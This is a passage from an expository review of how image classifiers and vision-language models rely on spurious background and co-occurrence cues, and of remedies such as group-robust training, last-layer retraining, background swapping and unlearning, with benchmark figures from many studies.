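The researchers then searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier give the object the background's class. The most effective insect background made the classifier label up to 52% of the other objects "insect". These figures are relevant when someone might choose a background to deceive the classifier. The 14.3-point figure is a better guide to how the background affects classification when a football happens to lie somewhere unusual.

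Better classifiers were less easily misled by backgrounds. Among the networks trained on all of ImageNet, the weakest lost 13.6 points of accuracy on random backgrounds, while the strongest lost 7.8. The strongest had learned more about objects and, to a lesser extent, about backgrounds. It guessed the class correctly from the background alone 20.6% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the weakest.

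ImageNet-9 treats a background as either matching the object or not, but a football on a beach is less odd than a football in an aquarium. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured the effect by degrees. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for every label, and labels that the classifier treats as similar have similar lists. For labels *i* and *j* with weight lists *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ, the distance is

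$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

The distance is zero if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Bersch and colleagues averaged it over ten classifiers, then pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds, covering the full range of distances between the pasted object and the original one. All 35 models they tested became less accurate as the distance grew, and accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairings.

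The steady decline in accuracy depends partly on how distance is measured. The distance here comes from classifiers, and distances based on a dictionary of word meanings gave curves of a different shape. Natural backgrounds accounted for most of the decline, whereas in human surroundings accuracy more often rose with distance. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. If so, a lawn is more likely than a living room to mislead a classifier.

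### Water birds in the forest

Waterbirds is the most widely used test of how far image classifiers rely on the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Species such as gulls, pelicans and mallards count as water birds, and all others count as land birds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training pictures, 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background.

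| Training pictures | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Water bird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Land bird | 184 | 3,498 |

Each cell of this table is a group. In the test pictures, half the birds of each kind are on water and half on land, so even the groups that are rare in training are large enough to measure. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training pictures.

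With standard training, a ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average is only slightly higher than a classifier could achieve from the background alone. Such a classifier, answering "water bird" for every water background and "land bird" for every forest, would be right on 4,555 of 4,795 pictures like those in training, or 95.0%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

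A network starts out close to that rule. After one pass through the training pictures, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. The remaining 299 passes raised the average by 3.5 points and the worst-group accuracy by 53. By the end, the network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 water birds in forests. It had evidently memorised some of these exceptions, since it did much worse on new ones.

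To counter this, Sagawa and colleagues changed what training minimises. Instead of the average loss over all pictures, their method lowers the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *g* for a group, and ℓ for the loss on a picture *x* with label *y*. With the usual training settings, worst-group accuracy rose only to 76.9%, because once the network had memorised the exceptions, the method had hardly any loss left to lower. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the training pictures, before the network could fit them perfectly, worst-group accuracy reached 86.0%. The method also needs a record of the background in every training picture, which is easy to provide for Waterbirds because the researchers pasted the backgrounds in themselves.

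Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, deliberately built so that bird and background match in 95% of the training images. It shows how a classifier behaves when a link is that strong, but not how many such links exist in ordinary photographs.

### Similar weaknesses in 89 models

Researchers can study ordinary photographs by sorting those already in a collection, as *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) did with ImageNet. Most of ImageNet's otters are in water, for example, but some are on land. To find spurious cues for all 1,000 labels, the researchers used a network whose internal units respond to patterns that people can recognise, and picked the five units that contributed most to the network's score for each label. Checking a million pictures by hand was impractical, so people looked only at the few that activated each unit most strongly and judged whether the unit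 responded to the object or to something else. A unit that responds to flowers detects part of the object for the label "daisy" but a spurious cue for "monarch butterfly". Of the 5,000 pairs of label and unit, 630 were judged spurious, and they affected 357 labels.

A picture's spuriosity is the average activation of the spurious units for its label, after adjusting each unit to a common scale:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x, c) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

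*S*(*c*) is the set of spurious units for label *c*, and *r*ᵢ(*x*) is the activation of unit *i* on picture *x*. The mean μ and the standard deviation σ come from all pictures with that label. If football were one of the labels and grass its spurious cue, a picture of a ball on a wide pitch would have a high score, and a picture of a ball on a carpet would have a low one.

Wang and colleagues then compared accuracy on the ten highest-scoring and the ten lowest-scoring test pictures for each label. All 89 models they tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the low-scoring pictures. This gap varied 3.1 times as much between labels as between models. The models also tended to have trouble with the same labels, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Wang and colleagues conclude that training data matters far more than how a model is trained.

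This is plausible, but the experiment hardly varied the training data. All the models except a few versions of CLIP were trained on ImageNet. The results therefore show that many architectures and training methods lead to similar weaknesses when the dataset is the same, but it is still an inference that another dataset would lead to different ones. ImageNet-9 gives this inference some support. A ResNet-50 lost 14.3 percentage points of accuracy on random backgrounds when trained on the nine classes alone, and 6.0 when trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the larger number of images or the finer labels caused the difference, but neither explained much of it.

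For 15.7% of the affected labels, models did worse when the spurious cue was present. Pictures labelled "car wheel", for example, usually show a car as well. Accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the pictures with the most car in them than on those with the least, presumably because the models answered with a kind of car. Many of these answers are hardly mistakes. For the five labels with the largest drops in accuracy, 80% of the pictures that scored high for the cue contained several kinds of object from the label list, compared with 8% of those that scored low. Similarly, if a label list included both "football" and "lawn", a classifier might label a picture of a ball on a large lawn "lawn", and someone would have to decide whether to count that as an error.

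### The bird that the network had learned after all

A classifier that labels a gull in a forest as a land bird may be unable to recognise the gull, or it may recognise the gull but give the forest more weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested classifiers on the same birds on a plain grey background to distinguish these cases. They trained the classifiers on three versions of the Waterbirds dataset, which differed in how many birds appeared on the matching background.

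| Birds on the matching background in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any pictures of water birds on land or land birds on water. It misclassified most pictures in its worst group, but when the background was removed, it recognised the birds about as well as the other networks did.

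Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a picture is close to the sum of separate scores for the bird and the background. Suppose positive scores mean "water bird", a gull adds 2 and a forest subtracts 3. A gull in front of a forest then scores −1, so the network answers "land bird". On a grey background, the gull scores 2 and the network correctly answers "water bird". Bayes' rule also combines independent evidence by addition when odds are expressed as logarithms.

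If the network has already learned the bird, it should be enough to change the weights. Most layers of a classifier turn the picture into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer adds these up with a weight for each. Kirichenko and colleagues kept all the earlier layers as they were, threw away the last one and trained a new one on a small set of pictures with equally many from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. (The starting figure is higher than the 60.0% of Sagawa and colleagues, because the result depends a good deal on the training settings.)

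The network had been trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds. ImageNet has dozens of labels for kinds of bird, so the network may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test with networks that had no earlier training. Each picture had a simple handwritten digit at the top and something harder at the bottom: another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could recognise the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. When the agreement was perfect, this still worked for digits and clothes, but much less well for cars and trucks. Shah and colleagues had found that networks made no use of the vehicles at all under those conditions. Even rare exceptions in the training pictures can thus be enough for a network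 to learn the object's features, although it may give them too little weight.

Bersch and colleagues found traces of the same thing in vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and collect the evidence in a separate summary. In some wrong answers, many patches pointed to the correct object, but the summary didn't. Taking the patches into account raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the correction. But in most of the extra errors on distant backgrounds, few patches showed any sign of the object, so a different weighting at the end can't correct them.

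### When the background is not the only cue

A photograph of a football match contains goals, players and boots as well as grass. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied what happens when a classifier has two spurious cues to choose from. Each picture in their dataset, UrbanCars, has a car in the middle, and the task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. The car appears against a city or country background, such as an alley or a forest road, and beside a city or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of one another, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither matches in 0.25%.

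A normally trained network correctly classified 97.6% of car pictures like those in its training set. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when the background was unusual and by 11.2 when another object in the picture was unusual. When both were unusual, it fell by 69.2 points, far more than the two separate losses combined. This happens because the network adds up scores from the different cues, and the car usually provides enough evidence to outweigh one misleading cue but seldom enough to outweigh two.

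Li and colleagues then tried several remedies that targeted only the background. Retraining the last layer reduced the accuracy loss from an unusual background from 14.6 to 9.8 points, but the loss from an unusual object grew from 11.3 to 13.6. Discarding training pictures until matching and unusual backgrounds were equally common removed the background problem, but raised the loss from an unusual object to 36.4 points. Retraining the last layer with both cues balanced reduced both losses, but accuracy still fell by 45.2 points when both cues were misleading. The success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, which has a single cue, therefore doesn't carry over to pictures with several.

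Alavi (2026) explains this effect in *Peel, Don't Whack* with a simple linear model, applied here to an invented example of footballs and basketballs. The visible shape favours the correct ball 9 to 1. Grass and a football goal each favour "football" 19 to 1, while a hall floor and a basketball hoop each favour "basketball" 19 to 1. The classifier multiplies these odds and identifies a football correctly if the result is above 1. The last column shows the odds after a remedy makes the classifier ignore the ground.

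| Picture of a football | Odds of "football" with all cues | Odds after removing the ground cue |
|---|---|---|
| On grass, with a goal | 3,249 | 171 |
| On a hall floor, with a goal | 9 | 171 |
| On grass, with a hoop | 9 | 0.47 |
| On a hall floor, with a hoop | 0.02 | 0.47 |

The remedy helps the classifier recognise the football on the hall floor next to a goal. But the classifier only recognised the football on grass beneath a hoop because the grass cancelled out the hoop, so it gets that picture wrong without the grass cue. Alavi proved that, in this model, removing a cue can lower accuracy for individual groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy. This fits the UrbanCars results, where the drastic remedy for backgrounds reduced the loss in accuracy on pictures with two misleading cues from 68.5 to 35.8 points.

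The theory assumes that the cues are independent and that the remedy removes a cue completely. In simulations that met these conditions, 98% of the predicted deteriorations occurred. The figure was 35% when Alavi altered only half of the training pictures.

A developer can only balance cues that someone has noticed, and some are unexpected. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training pictures of cardboard boxes have a Chinese watermark across the middle, from the websites of carton factories. Adding a similar watermark to the ImageNet test pictures reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%.

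### Putting the object somewhere else

Retraining the last layer requires pictures that break the correlation. If nobody has photographed a football away from grass, a developer can cut out the ball and paste it onto another background. Roder and Schweighofer automated this in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (June 2026). For the Waterbirds dataset, they marked roughly which patches belonged to the bird in 287 training pictures, and a small network learned from these to find the birds in the rest. A second network filled the holes left in the backgrounds. During training, the software repeatedly pasted birds onto random backgrounds, so the background was no longer correlated with the kind of bird.

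When the training pictures included the usual exceptions (water birds on land and land birds on water), last-layer retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.7%, and background swapping scored more than two points higher. The difference was much larger when Roder and Schweighofer removed all the exceptions from the training pictures. Background swapping then reached 92.2%, compared with 33.4% for standard training. Last-layer retraining reached only 15.1%, because there were no exceptions from which to build a balanced set.

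The pasted pictures don't have to look realistic. Scrambling the pixels of a background, instead of using a network to fill the hole in it, lowered accuracy by only about two points. Cutting off part of the bird lowered it much more. The method also didn't help where standard training already worked well. In the easiest of several tests with dog breeds, where all breeds shared one background in a tenth of the training pictures, worst-group accuracy was 88.9% with swapping and 89.1% without.

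In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (July 2026), Yadav, Sharma and Yadav used a diffusion model to make four versions of every training picture, keeping the object but replacing the background using prompts such as "lake", "mountain" and "forest". They first trained the classifier to produce similar features for the same object regardless of background. They then trained it with the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which reduces the loss on the group where it is highest.

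| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | Last-layer retraining | Generated backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 92.3% | 92.5% |
| MetaShift | 61.3% | 72.8% | 81.7% |
| NICO++ | 74.9% | 87.3% | 87.4% |

MetaShift and NICO++ are two other collections in which the surroundings change between training and testing. The gains over standard training are large on both, as they are on Waterbirds. Only the gain on MetaShift is sizeable when the comparison is with last-layer retraining, which takes far less compute. Waterbirds leaves little room for improvement, since even a network trained and tested on birds against plain grey had a worst-group accuracy of 95.5%. The generated pictures weren't enough by themselves, as worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6% when Yadav and colleagues left out the step that makes the features similar.

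Automatic editing carries a risk of its own, because the software may damage the object or paint over it. Alavi calculated how many spoiled pictures a classifier can tolerate. If the object's appearance agrees with the label in a share *p* of the pictures, and one spurious cue that the edits don't touch agrees in a share ρ, then all groups come out right as long as the spoiled share stays below

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \rho}{2p - 1}$$

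With *p* = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8, the limit is 12.5%. If the edits cover every spurious cue, ρ is effectively 0.5, and the limit rises to 50%. These limits again apply to the simple linear model with unlimited data. If a classifier fits every training picture exactly, a single spoiled picture can make it ignore the object.

### What a classifier loses without context

All these remedies make a classifier ignore information that is often correct. Only about 3% of the normal test pictures in ImageNet-9 had a background that misled a classifier which would otherwise have recognised the object. Bersch and colleagues found that their models chose the correct label out of 1,000 for 13.3% of backgrounds without any object. The models were 12 to 16 percentage points less accurate on objects shown against black, white or random noise than on the original photographs.

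That loss is probably an upper limit on how much context helps, because a cut-out object on black also looks unlike anything in the training pictures. Results from Xiao and colleagues can help separate the effect of missing context from the effect of unfamiliar images. They trained the same kind of network on three versions of ImageNet-9 and tested each network on several other versions.

| Test pictures | Trained on normal pictures | Trained on same-class backgrounds | Trained on random backgrounds |
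|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.0% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Object on a same-class background | 73.8% | 74.4% | 71.3% |
| Object on a random background | 53.6% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| Background only | 40.5% | 41.6% | 14.6% |

Training on random backgrounds lowers accuracy on normal pictures from 86.0% to 73.2%, mostly because the training pictures are pasted together. The network in the middle column also trained on pasted pictures but could still use the background as a clue, and it reached only 75.0%. Pasting therefore accounts for about 11 of the almost 13 points lost, and losing the background as a clue accounts for about 2. Losing that clue also raises accuracy on random backgrounds by 20 points.

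These averages come from pictures in which most objects are easy to see. Xiao and colleagues point out that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted, and a classifier for wide shots of football matches would presumably lose more than 2 points of accuracy without the pitch. However, a developer can make a classifier rely less on the background without losing all the accuracy that the background adds. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on equal numbers of normal pictures and pictures with random backgrounds, the network became much better at recognising objects on random backgrounds, and its accuracy on normal pictures fell only slightly.

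## Associations in models that connect pictures with words

An image-text encoder such as CLIP learns from captions, so it can link grass to any word that people write under pictures, whereas an image classifier can link grass only to the labels on its list. Other systems built on these encoders can inherit their associations. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use one to process the picture, and several image generators use one to process the prompt.

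### How a word comes to stand for a scene

CLIP's picture network turns a picture *x* into a vector φ(*x*), and its text network turns a caption *t* into a vector ψ(*t*). Multiplying the two vectors number by number, adding up the products and dividing by a scaling factor *T* gives a score *s*(*x*, *t*) for how well the picture and the caption match. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, write the loss for a batch of *N* pairs as

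$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln\frac{e^{s(x_i,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_i,t_j)}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \ln\frac{e^{s(x_j,t_j)}}{\sum_i e^{s(x_i,t_j)}}$$

The sum over *i* makes the loss low when each picture matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. The sum over *j* does the same when each caption matches its own picture better than the other pictures. Researchers call this contrastive training.

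Suppose a batch of four captioned images includes a photograph of a match with the caption "football". From the green of the pitch, the encoder gives that caption a score of 3 and the other three captions a score of 0. The right caption then has a probability of e³/(e³ + 3) ≈ 0.87, for a loss of 0.14, so learning to detect the ball would lower the loss only a little. If one of the other captions is "cows in a meadow" and also scores 3 because of the green, the probability falls to 0.48 and the loss rises to 0.74. Learning to detect the ball would now lower the loss much more, but the grass still helps to rule out the other two captions.

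The picture's vector covers the pitch, the players and the stands as well as the ball. When the caption is only "football", training moves the vector for that word towards all of them. In theory, this needn't do much harm, because an ideal encoder would use the grass only when the ball is hard to see. The average loss is lowest when the score of a picture and a caption equals their PMI plus a constant. Suppose that every football picture in the invented collection of 10,000 photographs has the one-word caption "football". A picture too blurred to show anything but the ground should then score ln 4 ≈ 1.39 with "football" if the ground is grass, and −1.39 if it isn't. A picture with the ball in plain view should score ln 20 ≈ 3.0 on any ground.

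### The purple lemon

Real encoders fall well short of this ideal. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP a picture of a lemon next to an aubergine. They wrote the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with five different endings and checked which version CLIP matched best to the picture. The best match was "purple" for the lemon and "yellow" for the aubergine.

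In *On the Bias of CLIP for Object-Attribute Recognition*, Yamada, Tang and Yildirim (2023) repeated the test with 494 pictures, each showing two kinds of fruit or vegetable side by side on a white background. CLIP was almost always right when a picture showed only one object. With two objects, its accuracy fell below the 20% expected from guessing, and in about 80% of cases it chose the colour of the other object. The position and size of the objects made almost no difference.

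Yamada and colleagues suggest this happens because CLIP treats both the picture and the sentence as a "bag of concepts", with no record of which concepts belong together. The picture contains lemon, yellow, aubergine and purple. The word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow, because lemons are nearly always yellow, so adding "yellow" hardly improves the match. Adding "purple" accounts for part of the aubergine, so "purple lemon" matches the whole picture better than "yellow lemon" does.

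If this is right, the error should depend on the objects having their usual colours. To test this, the researchers generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as a red lemon and a green aubergine. CLIP then chose the two colours in the picture about equally often. It no longer chose the wrong colour more often than the right one, but it still didn't connect the right colour with the right object.

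The same bias appeared with parts of objects, such as the leaves of a plant or the wheels of a car. Yamada and colleagues also examined 100 of CLIP's mistakes on colour questions from VQA-v2, a standard collection of questions about ordinary photographs, and attributed about half to this bias. By the same reasoning, if "football" accounts for grass as "lemon" accounts for yellow, adding "on grass" to the caption "a football" would hardly improve its fit with a picture of a football match.

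The strength of the bias seems to depend on the training method. BLIP and BLIP-2, two models that combine contrastive training with learning to write captions, showed more of the bias when they matched pictures with sentences than when they wrote text. OFA, which learned only by producing text, showed almost none. But OFA differs from the others in more than its training method, so the difference between the two tasks within BLIP and BLIP-2 is better evidence.

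### Common things in rare pairs

Qu and Xie measured how CLIP's accuracy depends on the strength of an association in its training data. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million picture-caption pairs. After removing filler words from the captions and reducing the rest to their basic forms, they kept the 21,718 words that appeared more than 10,000 times and calculated the PMI of each pair of words. PMI accounts for how common each word is, so it distinguishes common words that rarely appear together from pairs that are rare only because the words themselves are rare.

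They then selected 200,000 pairs, each consisting of a word from an ImageNet label and another word. Some pairs were strongly associated, and others never occurred together in the captions. For each pair, a language model wrote a realistic caption and the image generator FLUX.1-dev made a picture from it. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then had to identify the ImageNet object by zero-shot classification, which means choosing the best match among captions such as "a photo of a broom", one for each label, without further training.

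The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Accuracy is measured over groups of pictures, so this means that average accuracy rises very steadily with PMI, not that PMI can predict the answer for a single picture. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Among four CLIP models trained on the same data, this gap was only slightly smaller for the largest model (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

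FLUX.1-dev may have trouble drawing unusual pairs, in which case some of the errors attributed to CLIP would come from the generator. Qu and Xie acknowledge this, and their next test partly avoids the problem. They took real ImageNet photographs and pasted a small generated picture of another object onto each at a random position, covering at most a tenth of the photograph, so the object CLIP had to identify was now real. The correlation fell to 0.75, but a gap of 10 points remained between the pairs with the highest and the lowest PMI.

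Training CLIP further on such edited photographs reduced the gap to 1 point on new photographs with pasted objects. But on the fully generated pictures, the results were almost the same as after further training on unedited photographs. CLIP may have learned only to ignore small pasted pictures. Qu and Xie suggest that the two tests measure different aspects of the model.

Their PMI counts words in captions, so it can also miss links to backgrounds that people rarely mention, such as the grass under a football.

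Further training can also create associations. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, trained a classifier for the ImageNet labels on top of CLIP. Each label *k* has a list of weights *w*ₖ, which started out as CLIP's vector for the label's name. During training, the weights moved away from the name and towards whatever helped to predict the label. Because words and weights share the same space, the researchers could compare the trained weights with the vector *m*(*c*) of any word *c* unrelated to the labels:

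$$s_{k,c} = w_k\cdot m(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}\cdot m(c)$$

A word scores high for label *k* when that label's weights lie much closer to the word than the weights of at least one other label do. "Firemen" scored high for "fire truck". To test the link, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl, and the fine-tuned CLIP recognised the bird in all of them. They also generated 1,000 pictures of firemen and a peafowl. The model recognised the bird in 5.3% of these and labelled 93.4% "fire truck".

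### Fire hydrants that aren't there

A typical vision-language model consists of a picture encoder (often CLIP's), a large language model, and a small network that translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. Qu and Xie tested whether the language model in LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this kind, would correct the encoder's weakness. They built a version with a CLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M and averaged the PMI of the words in each question and its answer.

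| Test | Correlation between PMI and accuracy | Gap between top and bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, generated pictures | 0.97 | 14 points |
| CLIP, photographs with a pasted object | 0.75 | 10 points |
| LLaVA, questions about writing in pictures | 0.70 | 15 points |
| LLaVA, open questions about photographs | 0.62 | 15 points |
| LLaVA, yes-or-no questions about photographs | 0.80 | 4 points |

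The standard version of LLaVA uses an encoder that OpenAI trained on a different, unpublished collection. It had similar gaps of 10 and 13 points on the two kinds of open question, so pairs rare in one large web collection are apparently rare in others too.

LLaVA also answered "yes" more often when the things named in the question were closely associated. Qu and Xie conclude that it tends to answer "yes" to such questions whatever the picture shows. But they measured this only on questions whose correct answer was "yes", so better recognition of closely associated things could also explain the result.

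Pictures that don't contain the object are a better test. *Seeing What's Not There* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a procedure called SpurLens. For each object, the language model GPT-4 lists things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks the pictures by how clearly they show each cue. The vision-language model answers yes or no to whether the object is present in each of the 50 or 100 pictures at each end of the ranking. SpurLens reports the cue for which the answers differ most between the two ends.

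Llama-3.2, a model from Meta, recognised fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes that contained one, but in only 83% of pictures with unusual settings, such as a warehouse. In street scenes without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often as in random pictures without one. The averages for the object categories in COCO show the same pattern in all four models tested:

| Model | Object recognised, cue present | Object recognised, cue absent | False report, cue present | False report, cue absent |
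|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.5% | 81.5% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.2 | 94.8% | 82.0% | 16.1% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.3% | 81.5% | 20.4% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 69.7% | 9.8% | 1.1% |

Choosing the cue with the largest difference makes these effects look somewhat bigger than they are. But SpurLens found larger differences than a control that picked the largest difference from several random rankings. The false-report figures leave out sports balls because many COCO pictures contain unlabelled balls, so a correct "yes" would have counted as an error.

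Hosseini and colleagues attribute the problem largely to the picture encoder. When they trained simple classifiers on an encoder's output alone, recognition fell by about 6 points without the cue, roughly as much as it did for the full Qwen2-VL model on the same dataset. But similar drops don't prove a common cause, and the language model also seems to contribute to the problem. When shown a completely black picture, Qwen2-VL still reported objects from the COCO categories 5.5% of the time, and Llama-3.2 did so 4.0% of the time.

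Changing the question didn't solve the problem. Telling LLaVA to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds raised its rate of false reports on pictures with the cue from 12.5% to 24.6%. Making it describe the picture before answering lowered that rate to 5.6%, but also lowered its recognition of objects without their usual cue from 85.2% to 72.0%.

### Questions that GPT-4o got wrong

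SpurLens depends on GPT-4 to suggest the cues, whereas *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from actual mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures incorrectly. The researchers asked GPT-4o which of these errors might come from a spurious correlation, then checked its suggestions by hand and kept 194. In one example, a model might answer that the weather is rainy because a person is holding an umbrella, even though the picture shows sunshine.

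For each of these errors, the researchers generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The resulting test, SpuriVerse, covers 124 kinds of correlation. In about a third of them, the misleading feature is an object that often appears with the wrong answer. In slightly more, it is whatever is most prominent in the picture.

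None of the 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested in 2025 scored above 35.0% on the original 124 questions, where guessing would give 40.7%. The models scored between 68% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. GPT-4o had already got every question in the test wrong, and other models may well give the same wrong answers, which would help explain the scores below chance. The best model scored 50.5% on the generated pictures, which are a somewhat fairer test.

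A warning helped more here than in the SpurLens tests. GPT-4o's score rose from 16.1% to 41.9% when it had to list potentially misleading features and then answer without relying on them.

Further training helped most. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on generated pictures for some of the correlations and tested it on others. Its score rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to avoid shortcuts in general, including some useful ones. The model may also have learned simply to reject the answer suggested by the most obvious feature, since that answer was always wrong in the training examples. This strategy would no longer work if the training set also contained ordinary questions. With such a mixed set, the model scored 64.8% on the unseen correlations and 74.5%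 on ordinary questions, which suggests that part of the improvement was real.

### Unlearning the link

Newer models still had this weakness in 2026, at least the small open ones. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) tested three models on pictures in which an object and its usual cue were each either present or absent. On the combination each model handled worst, Qwen3.5-9B was right 47.5% of the time, Qwen3-VL-8B 46.3% and the older LLaVA-1.6 32.0%.

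The paper's method, PURGE, tries to remove such links from a finished model. Its most successful version finds cues in much the same way as SpurLens and sorts the pictures into sets. For the fire hydrant, pictures of hydrants away from streets go into a "retain" set, on which the model should keep answering "yes". Streets without hydrants go into a "forget" set, on which it should stop doing so. The loss combines the usual loss on the retain set with a penalty on the forget set. The penalty that worked best in most tests was

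$$\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\ln\!\big(1+\rho^{\beta}\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{yes})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{yes})}$$

Here ρ is the probability of a false "yes" divided by its value before unlearning, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and β controls how sharply the penalty responds to ρ. A simpler penalty pushes the logarithm of this probability down with the same force even when the probability is already low, which can damage the rest of the model. The force of this penalty weakens as the probability falls, in proportion to ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β). If β is 1, this fraction is 0.5 at the start and 0.09 once the false "yes" has become ten times less likely.

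After unlearning, accuracy on the worst combination rose to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B, 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6. In a separate test on pictures that showed an object's usual surroundings but not the object, the rate of false reports fell from 56–65% to 12–23%, depending on the version of the method and the type of picture.

This result does not appear to come simply from answering "no" more often. On POPE, a standard test of whether models can tell which objects are in a picture, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" to about half of the questions both before and after unlearning, but the share of present objects it recognised rose from 80.7% to 99.2%.

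PURGE achieved these results by adjusting only the language model and, in LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, the network that connects it to the picture encoder. It left the encoder unchanged. Even if the bias begins in the encoder, as Hosseini and colleagues believe, the encoder's output evidently contains enough information about the object for later parts of the model to use. Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same when they retrained only the last layer of a classifier.

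The method also seems to cause few new errors. On a set of 2,400 questions about misleading cues, it corrected 464 of LLaVA's answers and made 18 correct ones wrong. On two other tests, it made less than half a percent wrong. But these tests all concern misleading cues or things that aren't in the picture, so they might not reveal a loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, like the loss Yang and colleagues found.

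### Finding links that nobody has suggested

PURGE can only remove a link if the cue has been identified. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to find cues without guessing them first. An image-text encoder ranks a set of pictures by how well they match a word, for example a set of only football pictures by how well they match "football". A captioning model describes every picture, and a language model extracts the things mentioned. If grass is more common among the top-ranked pictures than in the whole set, the encoder associates "football" with grass.

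The captioning model will overlook some things and imagine others. If it mentions grass in a share α of the pictures that show grass and a share β of those that don't, the observed difference in frequency is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

If 80% of the football pictures show grass but 98% of the top-ranked ones do, the true difference is 18 points. If the captions mention grass in 30% of the pictures that show it and in 2% of the others, the observed difference is only about 5 points, but it has the right sign. Parent and colleagues conclude that even a biased captioning model preserves the direction of an association. But their proof assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the set. If the captions mention grass more reliably for wide views of a pitch, and the encoder ranks those views highly, the observed difference could be too large.

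The encoder AIMv2 ranked portraits of Asian women unusually high for the word "person" in the FairFace collection. Their share of the top-ranked portraits was 18.7 percentage points higher than their share of the whole collection. In another portrait collection, the difference was 16.8 points. Across several encoders, 14 of the 15 associations that could be compared had the same direction in both collections, so those 14 are unlikely to result from the quirks of one collection.

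Parent and colleagues also tested whether the words they extracted could predict the ranking. A classifier used each picture's similarity to 16 of these words to predict whether the picture would be in the top 5%. Its average AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that the classifier rates a random top picture above a random other one. For jewellery, the best of four alternative methods reached 0.80. A check on Waterbirds is less informative because it shows only that words such as "water" and "forest" appeared often in the captions.

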